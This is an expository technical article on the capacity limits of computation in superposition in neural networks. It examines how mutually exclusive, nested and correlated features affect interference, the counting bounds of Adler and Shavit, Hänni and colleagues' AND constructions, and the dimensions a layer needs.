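# Mutually exclusive and correlated features in the capacity limits of computation in superposition

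## Features, superposition and interference

A layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute, describe that list in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a photograph containing a dog. Networks seem to represent far more features than they have neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a search that found about twelve million features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers who ran the search thought this count was orders of magnitude too low. When features outnumber neurons, they have to share neurons, which is called superposition. Theorists have worked out limits on how many features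 a layer of a given size can hold this way, and on how many new features it can compute from them. Those limits depend on assumptions about which features can be present at the same time.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the standard account of superposition. Each feature has a feature direction, a vector that the layer adds to its activations when the feature is on. The features that are on for a given input form the active set, and the activation vector is the sum of their directions. The directions of all the features form the dictionary. Real features come in degrees (a passage can be more or less sarcastic), but capacity theory mostly treats each one as either on (1) or off (0). Throughout, m is the number of features, d is the width of the layer (its number of neurons, or dimensions), and k is the number of features on at once. Superposition means that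 m is larger than d.

A later part of the network can check whether a feature is on by taking the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is the feature's read. If all the directions had length one and were at right angles to each other, every read would be exactly 1 or 0. But d dimensions have room for only d directions at right angles, so in superposition some of them must overlap.

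### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, as unit vectors 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two is −0.5.

When only A is on, the layer holds (1, 0). The read for A is 1, as it should be, but the reads for B and C are −0.5 each instead of 0. This error is interference, the part of a read that comes from other active features. When A and B are both on, the layer holds A + B = (0.5, 0.87). The read for A is then 0.5, because A's own direction contributes 1 and B's contributes −0.5. The read for B is 0.5 for the same reason. The read for C, which is off, is −1, because A and B each contribute −0.5.

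| Features on | Activation vector | Read for A | Read for B | Read for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A decision threshold of 0.25 reads every feature correctly when none, one or two of the three features are on. When all three are on, no method of reading can work, because their directions cancel and the layer holds the same vector as for an empty input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this arrangement to show that well-separated directions do not guarantee recovery. Recovery also depends on which combinations of active features can occur.

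All overlaps in the triangle are negative, so interference can only lower a feature's readout, and a threshold just above zero removes every false positive. But d dimensions hold at most d + 1 directions that all overlap negatively. With more directions, some overlaps can be positive, and interference can make an inactive feature look active.

### Why sparsity makes room

Features are sparse when only a few of the many possible ones are on for any given input. For example, most sentences do not mention Martin Luther King, and most image patches do not contain a dog's head. Elhage and colleagues showed how sparsity affects the number of features a network represents by training very small networks to compress five features into two neurons and then reconstruct them. In their synthetic data, each feature was off with a set probability, independently of the others. When the features were usually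 on, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023), uses a counting argument to explain why a network can represent more features when some never occur together. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states. If features can combine in any way, n of them produce 2ⁿ different active sets, so ten neurons can represent only ten features. If at most two features are ever on at once, there are 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 active sets, and the same neurons can represent 44 features. If at most one is on, they can represent 1,023. Every combination that never occurs frees a state for something else. The argument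 only counts states, and a network still needs a workable way to read them, which requires a nonlinear step when there are more features than neurons.

When features are linear directions read with a threshold, crowding them together causes interference. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, as *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) notes for the synthetic data it uses to test interpretability tools. Each active feature adds one such overlap to a given read. The overlaps are as often positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and k of them add up to about √k times the size of one, which makes the interference of order √(k/d). For a dictionary of random Gaussian directions, *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact mean and variance of a read, which are 0 and k/d for an inactive feature and 1 and (k + 1)/d for an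 active one.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and represents a million features, ten of which are active at once. Typical interference is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between off and on, is then five standard deviations above the mean reading of an inactive feature, and normally distributed interference exceeds it about three times in ten million. Across a million features, that gives roughly one false alarm in every three inputs. If forty features are active instead, typical interference doubles to 0.2, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations away, and the layer produces around 6,000 false alarms on every input. The width needed grows in proportion to the number of active features, k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features, m.

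That rule assumes that the overlaps have unrelated signs and so partly cancel. If all k overlaps had the same sign, interference would be of order k/√d, which for ten features in 1,000 dimensions is 0.32 instead of 0.1. This almost never happens with random directions and an arbitrary active set. But a trained network's directions are not random and its active sets are not arbitrary, so the overlaps may not cancel as well.

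### Storing features and computing new ones

So far the layer has only kept its features readable, but networks also have to combine them. If one feature is on for French texts and another for recipes, a later layer may need a feature that is on only for French recipes. The standard test case is the pairwise AND, an output that is on exactly when two given input features are both on.

The usual way to compute an AND is with a ReLU neuron, which adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For on/off inputs x₁ and x₂, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes their AND exactly. The value inside the ReLU is −1 when both inputs are off, 0 when one is on and 1 when both are on, so the output is 1 only when both are on and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons to compute every pairwise AND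 of a thousand features.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to share the neurons. Each neuron takes its input from a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both "French" and "recipe" gives an estimate of "French and recipe". Suppose there are fifty such neurons, and two of them also have "dog" in their subsets. On a French text about dogs that isn't a recipe, those two neurons wrongly output 1 and the other forty-eight output 0, so the average is 0.04, which is close to zero. On a French recipe for dog biscuits, the average is 1.04. These errors are also interference, but they come from features that share a neuron rather than from overlapping directions. Sparsity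 keeps them small here too, because few other features are on to cause them.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, both kinds of interference occur, and the decisions get harder. Li and colleagues consider the simplest version, in which each pair has its own output unit that adds the two reads and compares the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is the number of features in the pair that are on (0, 1 or 2), so a threshold of 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5. Reading one feature has the same margin, but the sum collects the interference of two reads, which has a typical size of √(2k/d). This is 0.14 in the earlier example, with 1,000 dimensions, a million features and ten on. Ten million pairs also have exactly one member on, and each could produce a false alarm. By Li and colleagues' exact formula, these pairs produce about 3,700 false alarms per input on average, while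 the same layer produced one in every three inputs when it only had to report its features.

Giving every pair its own output unit also obscures how many parameters the network needs. Its weights have to specify which outputs it computes, and that takes parameters however few features are on. According to Adler and Shavit, m' features can be stored using on the order of log m' neurons, but computing m' pairwise ANDs takes at least on the order of √(m' log m') neurons.

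### Features that are not free to combine

So far, the interference has depended on k, the number of active features, but not on which k features are active. Real features, however, are often strongly correlated, so some tend to be active together and others rarely or never are.

Features for the language of a text are nearly mutually exclusive. A page is normally in one language, so if the French feature is on, the German and Japanese features are off. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in two models of Google's Gemma 2 family and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 family. They ran translations of the same sentences in ten languages through the models and extracted features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions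 from a large set. Some features had a high average activation in one language and a very low one in all the others. The exclusivity is only approximate. When a French noun ended an otherwise Spanish sentence, Gemma 2's Spanish feature was more active on it than on the noun alone, and its French feature was less active, so both were active on the word to some extent. In several layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features.

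The features for animal and dog are often on together. Dog is never on without animal, but animal is on without dog when the text is about a cat. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that real features are "rarely independent" and build such dependence into their synthetic data. They place 10,880 of their 16,384 features in trees like one that runs from animal through dog to golden retriever. A child can be on only when its parent is, and siblings such as dog and bird are never on together.

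The words of a Christmas article are a looser case, since no rule ties them together. Many articles mention December without Christmas, but "Christmas", "December" and "carol" appear in the same articles far more often than they would if each appeared independently. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use December and Christmas as their example of such a pair, and they measured this kind of co-occurrence across ten thousand common words in Wikipedia text.

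In the triangle from the earlier table, the error can depend heavily on which features occur together. If its three directions represent French, German and Japanese, texts in a single language never produce the last two rows of the table, and two neurons represent three features without error. If the directions instead represent "Christmas", "December" and "carol", the last row becomes common. An article with all three words then leaves the layer at (0, 0), the same value as an article with none of them. The two cases can be equally sparse. If each feature is on in one input out of a hundred, the average number on is 0.03 in both. The error would be smaller for animal and dog. When dog is on, it would read 0.5 instead of 1, because animal is always on too.

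When features are mutually exclusive or correlated, their ANDs are affected too. The AND of "French" and "German" is never on, the AND of "animal" and "dog" is the same as "dog", and the AND of "Christmas" and "December" is hard to distinguish from either feature alone. A layer that computes all the pairwise ANDs of such features has less to do than the number of pairs suggests, though how much less is not obvious.

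Most of the theory ignores mutual exclusion and correlation between features. It either allows every set of active features up to some size or draws the set at random, as Li and colleagues do. *The Ball and the Box* leaves these relations out, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes independent features, though its discussion of limitations acknowledges that real features co-occur and leaves the effect to future work. Prieto and colleagues criticize superposition research in general for the same omission. This raises the question of how many features a layer can hold, and how many new ones it can compute, when some never occur together and others nearly always do.

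## What the capacity bounds assume about features active together

How exclusive or correlated features affect a capacity result depends on what its proof assumes about the set of active features. The main results use three models of the input. Only one makes features independent, and the main limits on computation do not use it.

### Three models of the active set

In the independent model, each feature is on with some probability p, regardless of which others are on. Elhage and colleagues generated the training data for their small networks this way. With a thousand features and p = 0.01, an average of ten features are on, but about 4% of inputs have fewer than four or more than sixteen. Every combination of features has some chance of occurring, so a guarantee in this model can only hold on average or for most inputs.

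In the random-k model, which Li and colleagues use, exactly k of the m features are active, and every set of k is equally likely. The features are nearly independent, but not exactly, because each active feature takes up one of the k places. When k is 10, two given features are active together about 10% less often than independence would predict.

In the any-set model, up to k features can be on in any combination, and the network has to give the right answer for every combination. The model has no probabilities. Hänni and colleagues use it, and so does *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy-model study of the same task. Adler and Shavit start from a more general model. Their admissible set, the collection of active sets that can occur, can be any collection, and they then add the condition that each active set in it has at most a few features on. In their set-up, a ban on French and German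 together means that the admissible set leaves out every active set containing both.

The any-set model can require a much wider layer than the random-k model. In the earlier layer, with 1,000 dimensions and a million features in random directions, a random set of ten active features typically produced interference of 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.5. But among a million random directions, some overlap unusually strongly with any given one. If the ten features that overlap most with "French" are the ones on, their contributions all have the same sign and add up to about 1.4, so the readout for "French" passes the threshold even when the text isn't French. The layer would need about 8,000 dimensions to bring that total below 0.5. Because same-sign overlaps don't cancel, the width has to grow with k². Shi and colleagues show more generally that a single linear map that reads back every combination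 of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active ones.

If features co-occur, a bad set like this can be active often. For example, if the ten clashing features represent the vocabulary of a Christmas article, the layer fails on every Christmas article.

A constraint among features rules out some sets of active features, so a network that handles every set of up to k features also handles those that remain. Constructions from the any-set model therefore work unchanged for exclusive, nested and co-occurring features, as long as no more than k are active at once. Limits may not carry over, because a proof that some width is too small relies on particular inputs. If the constraint rules out those inputs, the limit may no longer hold.

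### Counting the functions a network must be able to store

Adler and Shavit's lower bound on parameters comes from counting the different functions a network must be able to store. They model a network as a fixed machine T that takes an input u and a string of parameters for a task F, and outputs F(u). The same T must serve every task in some class, with only the parameters changing from task to task. They call this a parameter-driven algorithm. They put no restriction on T, which need not even be computable, so their result holds for any activation function, wiring or depth.

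Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a class of N different functions that T computes without error. It states that almost every function in the class needs a parameter string of at least log₂ N bits. The proof is short:

- Alice wants to send Bob a message of log₂ N bits. They have agreed beforehand on a numbering of the functions, so that each message corresponds to one function.
- Alice looks up the function for her message and sends Bob its parameters.
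- Bob runs T with those parameters on every admissible input. Since the functions all differ somewhere on these inputs, he can tell which one he has, and so he recovers the message.
- If the parameters were usually shorter than the message, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

Taken literally, the theorem is a few bits too strong, because strings can have different lengths and there are nearly N strings shorter than log₂ N bits. The difference hardly matters, since fewer than one function in a thousand can have a string more than ten bits shorter than log₂ N. In a network with a fixed number of weights at a fixed precision, all the strings have the same length, so they must be at least log₂ N bits long.

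The argument depends only on how many functions there are and whether the admissible inputs are enough to tell them apart. It uses no probability distribution over inputs, so it does not assume that features are independent, and it makes no difference how often each input occurs or whether one feature's presence affects another's.

To apply the theorem to pairwise ANDs, Adler and Shavit fix a list of m' pairs of features and consider every order in which the network might have to output their ANDs. Each of the m'! orders is a different function, and distinguishing them takes log₂(m'!) bits, which is of order m' log m'. If the weights form square matrices with a constant number of bits per weight, the width has to be at least of order √(m' log m'). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, which Adler and Shavit describe as the first limit on computed features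 that is less than exponential in the number of neurons. For a million ANDs, log₂(m'!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a network with a single matrix of 8-bit weights needs about 1,500 neurons or more.

The order of the outputs matters because a later layer expects each feature in a particular place, but later layers could conceivably adapt to any order. Adler and Shavit therefore also treat the unordered problem, where the class consists of all the ways to choose m' pairs from the m(m − 1)/2 available. The bound is then m' times the logarithm of (number of pairs ÷ m'). For a thousand ANDs among a thousand features, the bound is about 9,000 bits, so choosing the pairs takes about as many bits as ordering them did. If the layer has to compute every pair, there is only one possible choice and the unordered bound is zero.

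### Which inputs the lower bound needs

The AND bound needs only one input for each pair on the list, with exactly those two features on and everything else off. The two features in each listed pair must therefore be able to occur together. If the list includes a mutually exclusive pair, such as "French" and "German", no admissible input turns that output on, so its place in the order no longer distinguishes one function from another. The count then has to be redone with only the remaining pairs.

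Adler and Shavit also bound a simpler task, Neural Permutation, in which the outputs are just the input features in a different order. This bound doesn't seem to need inputs with two features on, so it should also apply to mutually exclusive features. The proof in Appendix A covers "all permutations on a set U" of inputs but doesn't specify those inputs. It involves |U|! functions, and m features can be rearranged in m! ways, so U should contain m inputs, most naturally the m inputs with a single feature on. If U also contained the inputs with two features on, rearranging the features would produce only a tiny fraction of the permutations of U.

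Inputs with only one feature on are enough to distinguish any two permutations, because different permutations send at least one feature to different outputs. The permutation bound therefore applies even when exactly one feature is on at a time. For example, a layer that has to permute a thousand such language features needs about 8,530 bits of parameters, even though the features never interfere with each other.

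Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that make mistakes. If the mistakes are random from run to run, Bob can repeat each run and take the most common answer. Systematic mistakes are harder to handle, because T may be wrong on the same fraction ε of the inputs every time. If all the functions in the class differ on only one input, T can ignore that input and needs no parameters. Adler and Shavit therefore keep only a subset of the functions, any two of which differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Bob's observations are then closer to the right function than to any other, as with an error-correcting code, and the argument still holds for the smaller class. For permutations of m features, the bound becomes the logarithm of ((1 − 2ε)m)!. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 6,570 bits instead of 8,530. For unordered ANDs, the bound falls to order m' bits, provided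 that ε is below 1/8 and the list contains at most half of all pairs.

This version comes closest to a probability law, since the fraction ε gives every input in U the same weight, so the choice of U matters. With 1,000 features and 1,000 ANDs, only 1,000 of the 499,500 inputs with two features on should turn on any output, so a network that always outputs zeros is right on 99.8% of them. Adler and Shavit point out this problem and avoid it by restricting U to the m' inputs that each turn on one listed AND.

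The bound that allows errors applies to inputs on which the network has something to compute. If one weighted errors by how often inputs occur in real text, a network could skip the ANDs of features that are rarely active together and lose little accuracy. Correlations would then matter, because they determine which ANDs are common enough to be worth storing. The published bound doesn't cover that case.

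### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also show how to build a network that computes any list of m' ANDs with on the order of √m' log m' neurons, when at most two features are on. This exceeds their lower bound by a factor of √(log m'), which is about 4.5 for a million outputs, ignoring constants. So a constraint among features that doesn't change the number of distinguishable functions can reduce the number of neurons by at most this factor.

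Each input feature writes a 1 to a random set of neurons, on the order of log m' of them. Averaging over those neurons gives 1 if the feature is active and at most about 1/log m' if it is inactive, because its neurons rarely coincide with those of the active features. To compute ANDs, every output gets its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. For "French recipe", the weights send both "French" and "recipe" to the same channel, and each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the channel is active only if both features are on. The network then averages over the channel, writes the result to a new random set of neurons, and uses two more ReLU steps to push small values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. This removes the noise, so any number of such layers can be stacked.

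This works well when each feature is in only a few ANDs. A feature that feeds many channels spreads over much of the layer and causes false activity elsewhere. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it appears in at most m'^(1/4) outputs (31 if there are a million outputs) and heavy otherwise. For two heavy features, they give each feature its own random set of neurons and read the AND where the two sets overlap, much as Hänni and colleagues do. A pair with one heavy and one light feature needs a mix of both methods. If the heavy feature appears in more than √m' outputs, they also add a detector that shuts down this part of the network when two such features are on.

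That detector works only when at most two features are active. If two of these very heavy features are on together with a light one, the detector turns off all the mixed outputs, including those that should be on. Adler and Shavit extend the construction to k active features, but this multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log m.

The neuron sets used to build the network are drawn at random. An unlucky draw can fail, so the network is tested on every pair of active features, and the sets are redrawn if it gets one wrong. The finished network has no randomness and is right on every admissible input, common or rare. If some features were mutually exclusive, there would be fewer pairs to test.

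### All pairs at once

Hänni and colleagues study the ANDs of every pair of the m features, which they call the universal AND. They count only the neurons in the middle layer, and they require each read to be within an error of ε from the correct 0 or 1 on every input with up to k features on. This is stricter than minimizing the average error, as Elhage and colleagues did in their toy networks.

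The construction described earlier spreads the computation across neurons that each take a random subset of the features, and the size of the errors depends on how often those subsets overlap. If each feature feeds a given neuron with probability q, then out of d neurons, two features share about q²d, three share about q³d, and four share about q⁴d. For d = 10,000 and q = 0.1, that is 100, 10 and 1 neurons.

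To read "French and recipe", one averages the 100 neurons that both features feed. There are three cases:

- If both features are on, each of the 100 neurons outputs at least 1, and so does the average.
- If only French is on, a neuron goes wrong when it also contains some other active feature. Each other active feature is in about 10 of the 100 neurons and adds 0.1 to the read.
- If neither is on, a neuron has to contain two other active features to go wrong. Each such pair is in about one of the 100 neurons and adds only 0.01.

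The middle case causes the largest errors. With French on and three other features active, the read is about 0.3 when it should be 0. With nine others it is 0.9, almost as high as for a true AND. All the weights are positive, so these errors never cancel, and they grow in proportion to k. To bring the error with nine others down to 0.1, q has to fall to about 0.011, and the layer then needs about 800,000 neurons for a pair to share 100. A thousand features have only 499,500 pairs, so one neuron per pair would take fewer. A million features have half a trillion pairs, so sharing neurons takes far fewer.

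In this calculation, m matters only because every pair must share enough neurons. Hänni and colleagues set q = log² m/√d, which gives each pair about log⁴ m shared neurons. For fixed k and ε, the width then has to grow only as log⁸ m/ε².

That applies when the inputs arrive separately, one number for each feature. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron adds up reads of its qm features, including the inactive ones. Each read has interference of order 1/√d (for fixed k) with random sign, so the total error is about √(qm/d). Up to logarithmic factors, q is about 1/√d, so the error is about √m/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is well above m^(2/3).

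Hänni and colleagues' August 2024 paper gives two exponents for the width needed in this case. The abstract gives a width of order m^(2/3), up to logarithms. The single-layer theorem gives √m/ε², but its proof only sketches how the errors add up, and the rough count above doesn't reproduce that smaller figure. The exponent 2/3 reappears in their theorem on deep networks, which need a width of about m^(2/3)k² because layers that clean up the interference have to alternate with layers that compute ANDs. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000 neurons and √m is 1,000, before logarithms. The larger figure seems safer to use for this construction.

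Layers with random Gaussian weights and no biases can do better still. The readout for "French and recipe" adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the others. When both features are on, their weights reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons, so the inputs to those neurons vary more widely and the ReLU gives a higher average output. When one of the features is off, the sign of its weight doesn't affect any neuron's output, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average. Other active features contribute errors of both signs, which shrink like 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues conclude that, for fixed k, the number of features can be any fixed power of d, even when the inputs are in superposition.

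The counting bound would require on the order of m neurons or more for all m²/2 ANDs, but the two results measure different things. The universal AND is a single function, so the network doesn't have to store a choice of pairs. The information that distinguishes one output from another is in the read vectors, one for each pair, which Hänni and colleagues leave out of their count. *Compressed Computation* writes these vectors as a second weight matrix, with an entry for every combination of neuron and pair, and treats the model as having two layers. This second matrix contains most of the parameters. Adler and Shavit make a similar point about *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the forum post that Hänni and colleagues' paper grew out of. The post's method uses fewer neurons than their bound allows because it keeps the inputs and outputs out of superposition.

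Hänni and colleagues warn that finding an AND in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it, because random weights make so many ANDs readable. They expect that a layer can both store and compute with around d² features, which agrees with the counting bound up to logarithmic factors.

### Where independence enters

An interference bound limits width by requiring interference to stay below the decision threshold. It applies to each input separately, so it depends on which features are active together. A counting bound considers all the functions a network might have to compute, and inputs matter only for telling these functions apart. The thousand languages above show the difference most clearly, because their exclusivity removes all interference between active features but does not reduce the network size needed to reorder them.

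Even in the interference results, the independence assumption mostly concerns the network. Li and colleagues draw the feature directions at random, independently of which features are active. This makes all features interchangeable, and their proof replaces the random active set with the first k features on the list. The expected number of false alarms, averaged over dictionaries, would be the same if those k features always appeared together. The same reasoning applies to the sharp width thresholds they derive for computing every pairwise AND.

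When active features are correlated, a cluster with badly overlapping directions causes the same errors every time it appears, because a particular network has one dictionary rather than an average over many. More importantly, a trained network's dictionary depends on the data. Training can give the French and German features overlapping directions because they are never active together, and keep apart the directions of features that often are. Li and colleagues' limits don't apply to such a dictionary, because they assume that directions are random and that each AND's read is chosen from the directions of its own two features before the input is known.

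| Result | Input model | What it limits or shows | Could a constraint among features change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation bound, Adler and Shavit | No probabilities; inputs with one feature on are enough | At least order m log m bits of parameters | Not by mutual exclusion |
| AND bound, Adler and Shavit | No probabilities; one input for each listed pair, with only that pair on | At least order m' log m' bits and √(m' log m') neurons | Yes, if listed pairs cannot occur together |
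| AND construction, Adler and Shavit | Any set of up to two features | Order √m' log m' neurons are enough | It still works; large savings are possible only if the number of functions falls |
| Universal AND, separate inputs, Hänni and colleagues | Any set of up to k features | A power of log m neurons is enough, not counting the read vectors | It still works; pairs that never co-occur need no read |
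| Universal AND, inputs in superposition, Hänni and colleagues | Any set of up to k features | About m^(2/3) neurons (abstract) or √m (single-layer theorem) are enough | It still works, and a smaller width may do |
| Linear reading of every combination, Shi and colleagues | Any set of k features | Width nearly quadratic in k | Yes, if the worst combinations never occur |
| Thresholds for random directions, Li and colleagues | Every set of k features equally likely | Width of order k log m | Not the average for random directions; yes for directions fitted to the data |
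| Toy networks of Elhage and colleagues | Each feature on independently | How many features a trained network keeps | Yes, because the network trains on the combinations that occur |

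## Exclusive, nested and co-occurring features, and the dimensions they need

A constraint among features frees capacity in a layer only by ruling out some sets of features that could otherwise be active together, so the amount it frees depends on which sets it rules out. People use "mutually exclusive" and "correlated" loosely, and some of the most natural examples don't fit the exact definitions.

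### Definitions and covariances

Two features A and B, on with probabilities p and q, have four joint states: neither on, only A on, only B on, or both on. A constraint rules out some of these states. The covariance of A and B is the probability that both are on minus pq, the value that probability would have if the features were independent.

If A and B, which are on with probabilities p and q, are mutually exclusive, their covariance is 0 − pq = −pq. If B is nested under A, as dog is under animal, both are on exactly when B is, so the covariance is q − pq = q(1 − p), which is positive unless A is always on. A co-occurring pair can be in any of the four on/off states, like an independent pair, and differs only in how often each state occurs. Both features are on with some probability r well above pq, so the covariance is r − pq.

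For example, suppose A is on in 5% of inputs and B in 1%:

| Relation | State that never occurs | Probability that both are on | Covariance | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | none | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutually exclusive | both on | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.02 |
| B nested under A | B without A | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.44 |
| Co-occurring (r = 0.006) | none | 0.006 | 0.0055 | 0.25 |

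For two features with these frequencies, covariance is lowest when they are mutually exclusive and highest when one is nested in the other. At any covariance strictly between those two values, all four states occur, so correlation by itself removes states from the admissible set only at the extremes.

Correlation is also a poor way to detect exclusive or nested features. The exclusive pair in the table has a correlation of only −0.02, because two rare features would seldom be on together even if they were independent. Similarly, if "golden retriever" is on in one input out of 10,000, and never without "animal", its correlation with "animal" is only 0.04.

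Correlation is a weaker sign of mutual exclusivity in larger groups. When exactly one of g equally common features is always on, every pair has correlation −1/(g − 1), the most negative value that all pairs among g features can share. This is −0.11 for ten languages and −0.001 for a thousand categories, although the rule is equally strict in both cases.

Clusters also have a strict version, in which the members are either all on or all off. The correlation between members is then 1, so the cluster is effectively a single feature. Signal-processing researchers call such a cluster a block.

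### Cases that don't fit neatly

The features "recipe" and "contract" rarely apply to the same text, but a catering contract might include a recipe. If each feature is on in 5% of texts and both are on in 0.01%, their covariance is −0.0024, almost the same as the −0.0025 it would be if they were strictly exclusive. But a network that must be correct on every admissible input gains nothing from this near-exclusivity, because the catering contract is an admissible input.

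Rare features can also appear mutually exclusive when they are independent. If "beekeeping" and "sonnet" are independent and each is on in one text out of 100,000, both are on in one text out of ten billion. Finding no joint case in a million texts is therefore not evidence that they exclude each other. Ruling out independence with 95% confidence takes about 3/(pq) texts without a joint case, where p and q are the features' frequencies. That is 1,200 texts for two features at 5% each and 30 billion for these two.

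Whether features exclude each other also depends on what counts as one input. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer has a separate activation vector for every token. Capacity limits apply to one of these vectors. A token can't be both an opening and a closing parenthesis, so those two features are exclusive. If each makes up 1% of tokens, their covariance is −0.0001. But in a system that compresses a whole paragraph into one vector, the input is the paragraph, and the two parentheses nearly always occur together. If 30% of paragraphs contain both and the rest contain neither, the covariance is 0.21 and the pair is a block.

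Month features that describe the current word, such as "this word is March" and "this word is June", are mutually exclusive. But a model's vector for a later token also carries information about earlier words, so after "open from March to June" it may need to represent both months. Features like "the text mentions March" and "the text mentions June" are probably positively correlated, since a text that names one month is likely to name others. Both kinds of month feature are children of a parent feature, "month".

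When Deng and colleagues put a French noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, both language features were partly active. One can still have an exact rule by allowing up to two languages per vector. With ten languages, this raises the number of allowed sets from 11 to 56, and the information needed to specify one from 3.5 bits to 5.8.

### Counting the active sets

By Olah's counting argument, each possible set of active features needs its own state of the layer. If each neuron has two levels, the layer must therefore have at least as many neurons as the number of bits needed to specify one active set. With s levels per neuron, the minimum is that number of bits divided by log₂ s.

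Suppose 20 of 20,000 features are on. If any 20 can be on together, there are about 10⁶⁸ possible active sets, and specifying one takes about 225 bits. If the features instead form 20 groups of 1,000, with exactly one member on in each, there are 1,000²⁰ possible sets, and specifying one takes 20 × log₂ 1,000, or about 199 bits. Exclusivity rules out all but about one in 40 million sets, but reduces the number of bits needed by only about 11%.

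The saving is small because most of the bits are needed to specify which member of each group is active. With k active features among m, one per group, this takes k log₂(m/k) bits. Allowing any k features to be active takes about 1.44k more bits (1.44 is log₂ e), less a small correction, because some groups can then have no active members and others two or three. The difference is roughly 1.4 bits per group whatever the group's size, so exclusivity saves proportionally more in small groups. Compared with independent features that are active equally often, it saves about 29% for groups of ten and 13% for groups of a thousand.

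Mutual exclusivity saves almost no storage in a group whose features are usually all off. If a group of 1,000 equally common features has a member on in only 1% of inputs, describing its state takes 0.18 bits per input on average. Independent features with the same frequencies would take less than 0.0001 bits more. Large storage savings therefore require groups that nearly always have a member on, such as features for the language of a text.

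Rare exceptions to exclusivity require more bits than their frequency suggests if the layer has to handle all of them. Allowing any one of the 20 groups to have two members on adds 13 bits, half of what exclusivity saved. If each group breaks exclusivity in 1% of inputs, the exceptions add only about 3.4 bits on average. A network that tolerates a few errors can also ignore the exceptions.

Nesting saves far more. Suppose there are ten top-level features, each with ten children and a hundred grandchildren, for a total of 1,110 features, and that siblings exclude each other. The most specific active feature determines the rest, which are its ancestors, so there are only 1,111 possible active sets, including the empty one. Specifying one of these sets takes about 10 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary set of three of the 1,110 features takes about 28.

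If siblings can be on together, an active set is any set that contains the parent of each of its members. In a single tree where every feature has at most two children, there are at most about 6.6 billion such sets of 20 features, or 33 bits. With up to ten children per feature, the limit is 83 bits. These limits don't depend on the total number of features, because each new active feature has to be a child of one that is already on. With many separate trees, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, additional bits are needed to identify the active trees.

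Blocks of features that turn on together save bits because identifying the active blocks is enough to identify the active features. If the 20,000 features form 4,000 blocks of five and four blocks are on, identifying the active features takes 43 bits.

| Which sets of features can be on, out of 20,000 | Bits to name one set |
| --- | --- |
| Any 20 | 225 |
| One in each of 20 groups of 1,000 | 199 |
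| The same, but one group may have two on | 213 |
| 20 connected features in a tree, at most ten children each | at most 83 |
| 20 connected features in a tree, at most two children each | at most 33 |
| Four whole blocks of five | 43 |

Loose clusters have no row of their own because they rule out no sets of active features, though they make some sets much more common than others. If four clusters of five are active and each member is on 90% of the time, about 53 bits are enough for the typical sets, compared with 205 for any 18 features. A network that has to be right on every admissible input doesn't benefit from this reduction.

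### Codes with one active entry per section

No layout can use fewer dimensions than the count requires. Communication engineers have studied how close one can get to that minimum when exactly one member of each group is on. In *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, Barron and Joseph (2010) designed a code that sends messages over a noisy channel as sums of vectors. The sender and receiver share a dictionary of random Gaussian vectors, divided into sections. For each message, the sender picks one vector from every section and transmits the sum. The receiver looks for the combination whose sum is closest to the vector that arrived. Each section works like a mutually exclusive group, and the number of entries in each vector corresponds to the width d.

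The channel's capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits per dimension, where P/σ² is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At a ratio of 15 the capacity is 2 bits per dimension, so the 199 bits of the example need at least 100 dimensions and the 225 bits need at least 113. Barron and Joseph proved that these codes work at any rate below capacity, with an error probability that falls exponentially as the code gets longer.

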